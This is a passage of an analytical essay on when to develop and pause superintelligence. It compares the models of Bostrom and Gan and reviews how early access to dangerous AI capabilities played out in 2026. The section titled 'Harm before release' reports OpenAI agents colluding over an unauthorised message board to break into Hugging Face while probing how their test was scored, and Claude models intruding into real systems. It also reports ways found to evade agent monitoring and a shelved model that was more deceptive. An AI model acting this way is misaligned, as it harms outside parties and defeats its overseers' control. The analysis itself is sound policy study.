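In these results, the main reason to hurry is that fewer people die before the system arrives and the rest reach a better life sooner. About 12 percent of the people in the model die of ordinary causes in five years. Faster learning matters less, because the surge comes whenever the system arrives, so a late developer gets all of it along with several more years of ordinary research. With a starting risk of 50 percent, developing on schedule and then pausing for 16 months leaves a 20 percent risk at launch, while hurrying leaves 26 percent. Bostrom's decision-maker accepts the extra 6 points in return for fewer deaths and an earlier start to the better life.

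Learning alone is a reason to hurry only if the launch date is fixed. The next table applies Bostrom's rates to a starting risk of 20 percent, again assuming AGI is five years away by default.

| Path | Launch (years from now) | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Develop on schedule, launch at once | 5.0 | 15.5% |
| Develop on schedule, pause 1.3 years | 6.3 | 8.1% |
| Finish 1.3 years early, pause until year 5 | 5.0 | 8.6% |
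| Finish today, pause 1.3 years | 1.3 | 10.5% |
| Finish today, pause 3.6 months | 0.3 | 13.9% |
| Finish today, launch at once | 0 | 20.0% |

If somebody is certain to launch in year 5, finishing the system 16 months earlier nearly halves the risk, because researchers spend those months working with the real system. This is the strongest argument for developing early in order to learn, but it requires a deadline that doesn't move when the leader speeds up. For example, a rival might release a similar system on a fixed date whatever anyone else does. If the rival speeds up as much as the leader, the leader gets no extra time with the system and has less time for safety work before it exists.

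The last row shows that hurrying and then not pausing is riskier than any other path, including never hurrying. This is hard to guard against because the developer hurries first, which can't be undone, and has to pause later, when it has a finished product and the most to gain from launching it.

Bostrom finds a pause most attractive when the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new regulator, and it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But when he wrote, it was unclear who was ahead, and any lead was a few months. That might cover the initial surge, but not the 16 months that matter most in his tables. A government moratorium could last longer, though he fears that it might push the work into the military or become a permanent ban. He stresses that nobody fully controls the timing and that his analysis does not on its own support any particular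 policy.

Bostrom also models a version in which nobody knows how dangerous the system is and researchers test it as they go. A system with a 30 percent risk of causing catastrophe fails a test 30 percent of the time. In the scenario from the tables, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 percent. He points out that testing helps only if the people in charge will delay a launch after a bad result.

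### Who counts, and who decides

The mathematician Olle Häggström found Bostrom's paper shocking from someone known for work on preventing human extinction. His main objection, in *Full speed ahead!*, is that the paper counts only people alive today and mostly only their wellbeing, though many people also care about what happens after they die. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and the paper does not discuss consent. He also worries that policymakers will take the results literally, despite what Bostrom says about their limits.

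A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* made the related point that, by the same reasoning, any earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom had already told another commenter that he would not endorse this moral view all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and that working out its implications is therefore useful.

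The best length of pause depends heavily on the moral view. Suppose AGI already exists and launching it today carries a 20 percent risk. Bostrom's assumptions favour a pause of 1.3 years. If the aim is instead to maximise humanity's chance of survival, and each year of delay carries a 0.1 percent risk of extinction from other causes, the same assumptions about how quickly safety improves favour a pause of about 33 years.

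Even a little concern for future generations can justify a longer wait before launch. One reader suggested assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. If the risk starts at 50 percent and safety work cuts it by a steady 10 percent a year, this assumption lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to about 19.6 and lowers the risk at launch from 19 percent to about 6 percent.

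Readers also complained that Bostrom treats superintelligence as nearly the only way to live much longer. He agrees that a medical breakthrough against ageing would justify a longer wait. In the five-year scenario with a 50 percent starting risk, the best pause would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years if ordinary mortality fell to the level he expects after AGI as soon as AGI became available. He does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. By his reasoning, faster research on ageing would reduce the harm of delay.

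These objections concern how much danger it is right to accept in exchange for time, and none of them weakens the claim that researchers learn faster from the real system.

### Was there anything to study in 2023?

Researchers have more to work with at the end of Bostrom's first phase, the period before AGI, than at the beginning. Dario Amodei thinks the past three years have made a very large difference. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so slowing down to fix their alignment seemed to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into how AI goes right and wrong. He believes an extra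 year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers spent it on alignment.

If he is right, the extra months from a 2023 pause would have done little for this kind of research, so researchers lost little by going without them. But a pause would also have delayed today's models, and researchers could still have studied them when they arrived, unless an overhang had shortened that later period.

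Extra time is also useful for things that don't require an advanced model. Amodei himself wants to slow down now partly so that the public can deliberate about AI, and that deliberation could have begun in 2023.

Amodei's claim supports a later pause over an earlier one, but it doesn't establish how late the pause should be. By the same reasoning, a lab leader in 2028 could look back on the models of 2026 as bacteria. Amodei doesn't want to keep waiting for better models to study, because building them is dangerous. He points to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computers that nobody had told them to attack, and he worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. He wants researchers to have time to study models strong enough to show dangerous behaviour but too weak to cause a catastrophe.

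This puts his pause earlier than Bostrom's, which ideally begins once developers have AGI. It also weakens the case for hurrying any further. If researchers haven't yet had time to learn all they can from today's models, a developer doesn't need to build the next one to learn more.

### Danger while researchers learn

In Bostrom's model, AI can cause a catastrophe only when somebody launches it, so a developer can keep a finished AGI in its data centre for years with no harm except the delay. He partly allows for a more dangerous world by doubling the death rate during the pause. In the five-year scenario with a starting risk of 20 percent, this shortens the best pause from 9.4 months to 3.6. But the danger in this version does not grow with the power of the system or shrink as researchers learn to control it.

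Gan's model covers both effects. It describes the danger as a hazard, the chance per month that people irreversibly lose control of AI, given that they have not lost it yet:

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × *e*^(−*S*).

State hazard is the risk of operating the current model, and step hazard is the risk of building a stronger one. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Each increase of about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) in *S* halves the danger from every later model.

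Gan uses this to ask whether a regulator can enforce both a ceiling on monthly danger and a limit on delay. Most of the numbers, like the 18 months for takeoff at full speed, are judgments by the AI Futures Project, which puts the chance that such a takeoff ends in catastrophe at 75 percent. A rival would need about 12 months to catch up with a leader that stopped, so the regulator can stretch takeoff to at most 30 months. The ceiling on danger is 4.92 percent a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each.

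If researchers had no safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, which implies a 94 percent chance of catastrophe within a month. That hazard is about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers must halve it about 5.8 times. Gan assumes that research at the usual level of effort removes 8.3 percent of later hazard each month. Giving safety research all of the lab's compute, twenty times its usual share, makes it only 2.74 times as fast because returns diminish. At that speed, each halving takes 2.9 months, and reaching the ceiling takes at least 17.2 months.

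That fits into 30 months, but 17.2 months is a minimum because it leaves no compute for customers or for developing the final model. Gan also examines a plan that a lab could carry out. The lab spends the first year entirely on safety, then follows its original development path with the smaller share of compute that this requires. The plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At exactly 69 percent, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent.

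If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can fulfill both promises. At half the assumed productivity, the minimum is about 34 months, which is longer than the period allowed.

Nobody has measured this productivity. Gan gets the 8.3 percent by working backwards from the AI Futures Project's guess that strict safety regulation would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. He treats that regulation as a 12-month pause. Gan's model therefore starts from the assumption that a month of pausing makes AI much safer, so it can't be cited as evidence for that claim.

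Bostrom's and Gan's guesses both sound reasonable, but they are far apart. At Gan's usual level of effort, research removes about 64 percent of the hazard in a year, which is close to the rate in Bostrom's initial surge. But Bostrom's surge fades after 3.6 months, while Gan's rate never falls. At Bostrom's rates, 30 months with the real system would cut the danger roughly in half, whereas Gan's example requires halving it 5.8 times. The two figures measure slightly different things (a probability at launch and a monthly hazard), but that does not explain such a large gap.

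Gan also tests whether a lab should advance further into takeoff before it pauses, so that researchers have stronger models to study. The lab takes one 12-month pause, moves its capability researchers' compute to safety, and then resumes its old path. If the productivity of safety research stays constant, the best time to pause is at the start, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. Pausing at the start remains best even if research becomes three times as productive by the end of takeoff, because knowledge gained early makes every later step safer.

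If half of what researchers learn stops being useful as models advance, delaying the pause by two months makes almost no difference. A much later pause does better only if research also becomes three times as productive. The best start is then month 9.2, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 27 percent instead of 30.

A limit on monthly danger restricts the choice further. Under those same two assumptions and a looser limit of 0.15 a month, only a pause that starts between months 13.5 and 15.8 works. Earlier pauses produce too little lasting knowledge, and later ones start after the lab has exceeded the limit.

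These results support learning by building less than Bostrom's do. Better opportunities to learn justify going further before pausing only if the lessons available now would be of little use later, as Amodei thinks was the case in 2023. But Gan compares only pauses during takeoff, so the results do not show that a pause in 2023 would have been best.

### When speed lowers the total risk

If safety research achieves nothing, going slowly can be more dangerous than going fast. One rule Gan examines fixes capability research at 7.7 percent of a lab's compute, down from half, and stretches takeoff from 18 months to 30. When safety research produces no knowledge, this rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the lab spends longer operating dangerous models before reaching the same endpoint. In ten versions of Gan's model where safety research works, the same kind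 of rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 15 to 71 points.

Gan takes the underlying accounting from a 2026 paper by the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who separate state risk, which builds up over time spent at a given level of technology, from step risk, which comes from each advance. Going faster lowers total risk by reducing state risk, as long as a fast advance is no more dangerous than a slow one. An earlier paper by Aschenbrenner reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. As Bostrom summarizes it, humanity may already be able to build technologies that could destroy it, while still being too poor to pay for much protection. Faster growth would shorten that period and could raise the chance of long-run survival, even if it increased near-term danger.

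Acemoglu and Lensman reach a different answer in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), which examines how quickly to adopt a technology while society is still learning about its harms. They argue that slow adoption is best because some harm may be irreversible. Gans (2025) also studies adoption during learning. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), whose work Gan summarizes, ask which rule holds up best in the worst case when nobody knows how people will learn about the danger. Their answer is a speed limit that adapts.

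Distinguishing development from release resolves part of the disagreement. Acemoglu and Lensman study how widely people use a technology, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner study how fast it advances. A developer could follow both arguments by building quickly and releasing slowly, as Bostrom proposes.

Whether it is safer to build the next model sooner depends on whether safety knowledge comes with time or only with progress in capabilities. Suppose operating the current model carries 1 point of hazard a month and building the next one carries 20. If waiting teaches researchers nothing, building after 6 months carries a total hazard of 26 points and building after 12 months carries 32, so building sooner is safer. If each month of research removes 10 percent of the remaining hazard from both sources, the totals are about 15 and 13, so waiting is safer.

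Irreversible harm matters for the same reason. When people can undo the damage, they can learn about a danger through early use, with little lasting harm. When they can't, they have to learn about it beforehand, in tests or on weaker systems. Amodei's two claims about learning therefore support moving at different speeds. If people could learn little from the models of 2023, they had little to gain by spending longer on them, but they have much to lose by rushing past the models of 2026 if those can teach them a great deal.

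## What has early access to dangerous AI capabilities taught?

Several times since 2019, a developer has had a capability it considered dangerous while few or no others could build it. If the learning premise is true, these developers should have learned things they could not have learned from weaker systems. For the lessons to protect anyone, people had to act on them before the capability spread. It also matters whether each lesson required development, limited release or general release.

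OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model that wrote passable news stories, in stages. In February 2019 it published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November. In the meantime OpenAI shared the model with researchers at several universities. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) reported that readers found the full model's text only slightly more credible than the next-largest version's, and that a detection program recognised about 95 percent of it. Limited release was enough to learn this. But by August others had the capability too, when two recent computer science graduates published their own version of the full model, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. By November OpenAI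 had seen no strong evidence of misuse, so the nine months mainly taught people that GPT-2 was less dangerous than its makers had feared.

### Adaptation buffers

Those nine months were a short adaptation buffer, a term Helen Toner proposed in 2025 in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* as part of an alternative to keeping dangerous AI away from criminals and terrorists indefinitely. Toner, a policy researcher, observes that the best model costs more to train every year, while any fixed level of capability gets cheaper once somebody has reached it. A terrorist needs only a fixed level, so rules meant to keep it out of reach forever would have to cover more people and computers each year and would become steadily less effective.

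She would rather use the delay before the capability spreads. Governments could train the operators of power grids and water systems, pay for defensive tools built on the best models, and plan for recovery after a major attack. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had argued similarly that controlling what developers build becomes less feasible as more of them appear, so society should also reduce the harm that a given spread of AI would do.

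Toner counts a buffer from the moment people can clearly see what bad actors will soon be able to do, so forecasters can lengthen it by making that clear earlier. Developers can also lengthen it by keeping their newest models private for months or years. By her standard, she thought the buffer for AI that helps novices make known pathogens had already begun in 2025, when OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to give such help.

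When tests on a weaker model give a clear warning, people can start preparing without anyone building the dangerous one. When only the dangerous model can give a convincing warning, building it sooner allows more time to prepare before its capabilities spread, but only if that spread doesn't also come sooner by the same amount.

Toner doesn't promise that a buffer will be long enough, because several threats might arrive at once, or a new technique might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. She also limits the idea to misuse, because people have long experience of adapting to the misuse of dangerous tools but no experience with machines more capable than themselves.

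### A head start for software defenders

In 2026 Anthropic tried to create a buffer of this kind on purpose. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it said could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a plan to withhold the model from the public and give it to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. They were to repair their systems before other developers built similar models. Many had already been using the model for several weeks.

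Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing in early June, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Later that month, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, according to Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026). Goldstein also mentions reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency, an American intelligence service, for offensive operations. If those reports are right, attackers on the American side also had a head start.

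Mythos Preview found flaws that people had missed for decades, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (22 May 2026) describes strong results from outside testers. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated multi-step attacks. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that it found with Mythos Preview in version 150 of its Firefox browser. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model when it announced Mythos Preview.

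Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denied that Mythos Preview found flaws better than other models did, and complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not explain. Mozilla's experience is evidence against his denial, though the comparison involves two versions of the browser as well as two models. Anthropic concedes that public models can find large numbers of flaws, but claims that Mythos Preview is better at finding the most sophisticated ones and exploiting them.

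The total number of flaws is large and hard to check. Anthropic counted more than 10,000 serious ones by late May. In October it said the project had found at least 129,000 verified flaws of all kinds between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). That figure comes from a survey of some of the partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Outsiders cannot tell how many of these flaws remain, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco repair their own products without announcing each fix.

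### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Outsiders can see more of Anthropic's own search of open-source software, the free, shared code on which most other software depends. The company reports flaws to each project's maintainers, who are often volunteers, and keeps a public count. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded that count soon after it went online. In the table below, the first column combines Coopersmith's record with the May update, and the second comes from the version that Anthropic (2026) published on 2 November. The last row is calculated from the others.

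| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by AI | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports patched | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, maintainers patched about 100 reported flaws a month while Anthropic reported about 640. At that rate, the 4,458 reports still open in November would take nearly four years to clear, even if no more arrived. The backlog somewhat overstates the remaining danger, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without saying so, some flaws are real but harmless in practice, and Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check. If every patch was for one of the 1,862 reports that outside security firms had checked, about a third of those would be patched. However, patched flaws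 still endanger users who haven't installed the patch.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much harsher, counting 217 fixes to Anthropic's 629. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) attributes the difference to counting methods. VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws, counted only the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger, while Anthropic also included fixes by maintainers who never replied to its reports. Anthropic's figure is the better measure of repairs, though it is still small.

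VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. But the number would also be low if defenders had fixed the flaws before attackers learned of them, so it cannot show whether the danger was exaggerated or averted.

VulnCheck's count of duplicates is more informative. In early September the ledger marked two findings as duplicates of flaws that someone else had reported or fixed, and by November it marked more than 1,600. Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches, so the jump may partly reflect bookkeeping. Even so, many other people were evidently finding the same flaws with other tools, and they may not all have been defenders.

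Some maintainers received more reports than they could handle, and in May several asked Anthropic to slow down. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, spent hours examining five flaws that Mythos Preview had supposedly confirmed and were left with only one, which was minor. VulnCheck says that of 34 later reports curl published, the project rejected 19, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine.

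### Which kind of access taught the lesson?

Within seven weeks of the launch, Anthropic had concluded that the human work of checking, reporting and repairing flaws now limited software security, rather than the work of finding them. It learned this about open-source code by running its own model, which did not require releasing it. The limited release extended the search to companies' private code, which Anthropic could not search itself, and showed that those companies could repair their own products faster than volunteers could repair open-source software.

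None of this required general release, but much the same could be learned from models already on general release. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code. The burden on maintainers was also visible by 2025, when they were complaining about floods of worthless AI-written reports, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The same post cites an academic test in which language models found under 20 percent of the flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026. Someone watching that trend in 2025 could have started hiring people to check and repair flaws before Mythos Preview existed. But seeing the real model made the need much harder to ignore, which may matter as much as learning something new.

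In response to what it learned, Anthropic gave money to open-source security groups, shared the tools its partners had used, and in October offered projects free scans. But checking was still slow, and by then people had reviewed about 6,000 of the more than 29,000 candidate flaws it had found. Anthropic (2026) announced a further programme for critical infrastructure that month and conceded that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

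### How long was the buffer?

The length of the buffer depended on the capability. It was close to zero for finding ordinary software flaws in large numbers, because public models could already do that in April. Rivals needed longer to match the full range of what Mythos Preview could do. On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, or 8 to 14 months after Mythos Preview's launch.

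At least one rival seems to have come close sooner. In July, agents built by OpenAI broke into an outside company during a test, which suggests strong offensive skill three to four months after the launch. But the break-in involved hundreds of agents working together, so it is weak evidence of how a single model would score on the tests that Mythos Preview had passed.

| Possible end of the buffer | Months after 7 April 2026 |
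|---|---|
| Public models find many ordinary flaws | 0 |
| A rival's agents break into an outside company | 3 to 4 |
| AI-assisted attacks begin a marked rise in Britain | about 5 |
| Many companies have comparable models (Anthropic's forecast) | 8 to 14 |

The buffer ends when a capability becomes widely available, which happens only if a developer sells it without effective safeguards, publishes a model's weights (the numbers that let anyone run it), or loses them to a thief. A rival's private model is not enough by itself. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters that pass some cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. TechInformed describes this arrangement, along with a May paper in which six of eight leading models almost never refused offensive security tasks. One company's filters cannot keep a capability scarce if its competitors sell it without effective safeguards.

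A company's filters can work quite well. In October, Anthropic tested its Claude Opus 5.5 model on 50 offensive cyber tasks. The safeguards blocked all of them for ordinary users. Vetted security teams with permission to stage attacks completed 34, the same number as without safeguards. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes using this difference in safeguards to give approved defenders more access than the public. If such filters hold up against people determined to get round them, a company can sell a model widely while limiting access to its most dangerous capabilities.

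It is harder to date the arrival of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Attackers were using capable ones by the autumn, but nothing reported about those attacks would require a model as strong as Mythos Preview. A reasonable estimate is therefore that cheap AI tools made a noticeable difference to attackers after five months, and that models like Mythos Preview will probably take eight months or more to become common.

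Either figure is short compared with the nearly four years it would take to clear the open-source reports at the current rate. Anthropic also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the best tools, but two months into the project it had about 200 partners. Repairing a serious flaw took only two weeks on average, so many more people checking and fixing flaws could greatly shorten the queue. More months with the model would do less good without those people.

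### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 3 November, Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the months ahead. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that defenders were by then finding and fixing flaws faster than ever. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. Experts had not yet seen attackers exploit flaws at the same pace.

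Three weeks later, however, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). Attackers had paired automated tools, originally made for testing defences, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) describes a similar rise in Japan, where the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. Many of the new cases probably involved AI.

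These attacks did not depend on the kind of flaw that Mythos Preview was good at finding. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools offered nothing a typical attacker could not already obtain. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The reliance on known weaknesses may also explain why officials saw no surge in the exploitation of newly found flaws in early November, even though AI-assisted attacks had been rising markedly since September.

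Anthropic's partners spent much of the buffer removing unknown flaws, while many of the first attackers targeted weaknesses that defenders had known about for years. The repairs still matter, because attackers with better models will probably look for the harder flaws later. But a different use of the same months would have done more against the autumn attacks. Anthropic's own May update had advised organisations to adopt standard protections that work even when a patch is late. Toner had suggested teaching infrastructure operators about the coming threat and helping them change their practices. Both measures depend on persuading thousands of organisations to do dull work promptly, which doesn't require access to a secret model.

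The attacks also suggest that withholding Mythos Preview did not keep AI out of attackers' hands. It may have kept the strongest model away from most of them, but an ordinary model was enough to exploit familiar weaknesses.

### Harm before release

In July 2026, during a test of cybersecurity skills, a large number of OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, an outside company whose platform lets developers share AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test, rather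 than to steal the answers.

Amodei concedes that the incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but argues that every leading AI company should act as if it had happened to them.

Anthropic had had similar trouble. Between 30 July and 9 September, it disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The first disclosure, listed on Anthropic's *Security* news page, covered three of them. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. The models gave too little weight to signs that their surroundings were real, and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they were doing. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also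 entered a company's systems during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three.

There is good evidence that developing dangerous capabilities early teaches us about them. Tests have shown how hundreds of agents would cooperate against their tester's wishes, and how an agent would behave when told that a real network was imaginary. Learning this required models that can act on their own for long periods, but they only had to be developed and tested, not released.

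They were also enough to cause the harm, a danger that Bostrom's model largely leaves out. The study put outsiders at risk because the tests gave capable agents a reason to attack something and the barriers containing the agents failed. A developer that hurries to build a dangerous system to learn from it therefore needs to set up secure testing before the system exists, which also takes time.

The lesson came too late to give anyone a head start, because by the time OpenAI and Anthropic had described their incidents, at least two other large developers had models capable of the same thing. OpenAI's own monitoring was also incomplete. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes a three-week test of the system as it stood on 21 July. Two researchers found several ways for an agent to evade the monitoring, and found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement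 learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. By October OpenAI was monitoring every such run, and every evaluation, for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

California has since sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in November. If the state is right, OpenAI could have learned much of this by testing its barriers with weaker agents first. The cooperation among agents may have been a surprise, but the need to monitor agents with hacking skills and check that a sealed test is in fact sealed was already known.

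### A model that stayed on the shelf

By late September OpenAI had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, a safety chief at the company, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

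OpenAI learned this from development and internal testing alone. If it had released the model, customers would have discovered the same faults by being harmed by them. The company also delayed the launch after a bad result, which Bostrom considers essential for testing to be worthwhile. The delay was short, and a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

The episode suggests that a developer can get much of the safety benefit of a dangerous system without releasing it. It gives less support to hurrying, because OpenAI would have found the same faults if it had built the model six months later, with better tests and monitoring. Other developers could learn little from a brief public explanation. For them to avoid the same faults, OpenAI would have to share its tests or let outsiders examine the model, as it had let METR's researcher examine its monitoring.

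### Warnings about encryption

The longest buffer may come from discoveries in cryptography. A large quantum computer could break much of the encryption now in use, so governments are moving to replacements. Many of these rely on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, because some lattice problems seem hard even for quantum computers.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography with results found by an unreleased Claude model. Three support the security of some kinds of lattice systems. The fourth gives a new quantum attack on certain problems involving lattices with extra structure. The attack's running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but far more slowly than an exponential. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident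 Review Group found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the main American lattice standards. The group expects the attack to improve and advises continuing the switch to the new encryption. On 3 December, the American standards agency NIST said it remained confident in its standards.

Anthropic had to develop the model to learn this, but it could publish the mathematics without giving anyone access to the model. The lesson is unusually easy to share because cryptographers anywhere can check a proof, and a proof does not help its readers build a stronger AI. It could eventually help an attacker, but the attacker would also need a large quantum computer and an improved version of the method. How long defenders have to respond therefore depends partly on progress in hardware, and not only on how quickly other developers catch up with Claude.

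A separate warning in the same week concerned encryption already in use. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026), American officials urged a faster switch to the new methods because of unpublished discoveries, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The British cybersecurity agency confirmed that these discoveries were separate from Anthropic's papers. On 2 December Anthropic published a joint statement on the switch.

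In this case, at least, people began to respond before any known attack. They may not finish in time, because banks, governments and device makers have to replace encryption in an enormous number of systems, and anyone who records encrypted messages today may be able to read them later. Secrecy gives them longer, but it also prevents most cryptographers from judging how urgent the work is. Rivals also learn that there is something to find, even from a warning without details.

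## Do few actors find restraint easier?

A developer that discovers a danger in its own systems can slow down alone, but then a rival that hasn't noticed the danger or doesn't mind it may take the lead. The agreement premise is that a handful of developers can solve this problem together more easily than fifty could. Researchers had been modelling such races for more than a decade by September 2026, when the heads of several leading AI companies said publicly that the whole field should slow down.

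### Two teams or five

The much-cited *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race to develop the first powerful AI. Each team's skill at building AI is a random number between 0 and µ. Each team also chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

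Two numbers determine how tempting it is to cut corners on safety. The first, µ, measures how much skill matters in winning the race. When µ is large, a team gains little by skimping on safety. The second, enmity (*e*), measures how much a team minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who builds a safe AI first, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

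In the simplest case, no team knows anybody's skill, including its own, so all *n* teams choose the same level of safety. Suppose one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning goes up by ε ÷ µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it already had a 1 in *n* chance of winning, and if it does win, a disaster is now more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when *se* ÷ µ = 1 ÷ *n*, which gives

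*s* = µ ÷ (*en*),

or complete safety if the result is above 1. With µ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five choose 0.2. The chance of disaster is therefore 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five.

The table gives the chance of disaster for µ = 1, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| What each team knows | Enmity | Two teams | Five teams |
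|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Its own skill | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's skill | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Nobody's skill | 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| Its own skill | 0.5 | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's skill | 0.5 | 42% | 67% |

Five teams are more dangerous than two in every row, but enmity matters too. When nobody knows anyone's skill, the danger depends only on enmity multiplied by the number of teams, so halving the enmity reduces the danger exactly as much as halving the number of teams. Two bitter rivals are only a little safer than five teams that dislike each other half as much.

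The race is also more dangerous when teams know everyone's skill level. The leading team then takes only as much care as it can without losing its lead, which is very little when a rival is close.

Adding teams can occasionally reduce the risk of disaster. When skill matters a great deal (µ = 5), enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own skill, the chance of disaster is 3.0 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. This is because only weak teams take risks in this case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

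Teams in the model cannot inspect each other, make promises or punish broken promises. The results therefore describe what happens when teams fail to agree, and suggest that failing to agree is usually less dangerous with fewer teams. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a related result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which dividing a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms shifts more of the pool towards speed.

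### Two rivals can still race

Gan cites a 1985 paper by the political scientists Axelrod and Keohane for the general result that rivals cooperate more easily when they are few and share a large stake. Numbers matter if every party has to watch every other, because going from five labs to fifty raises the number of pairs from 10 to 1,225.

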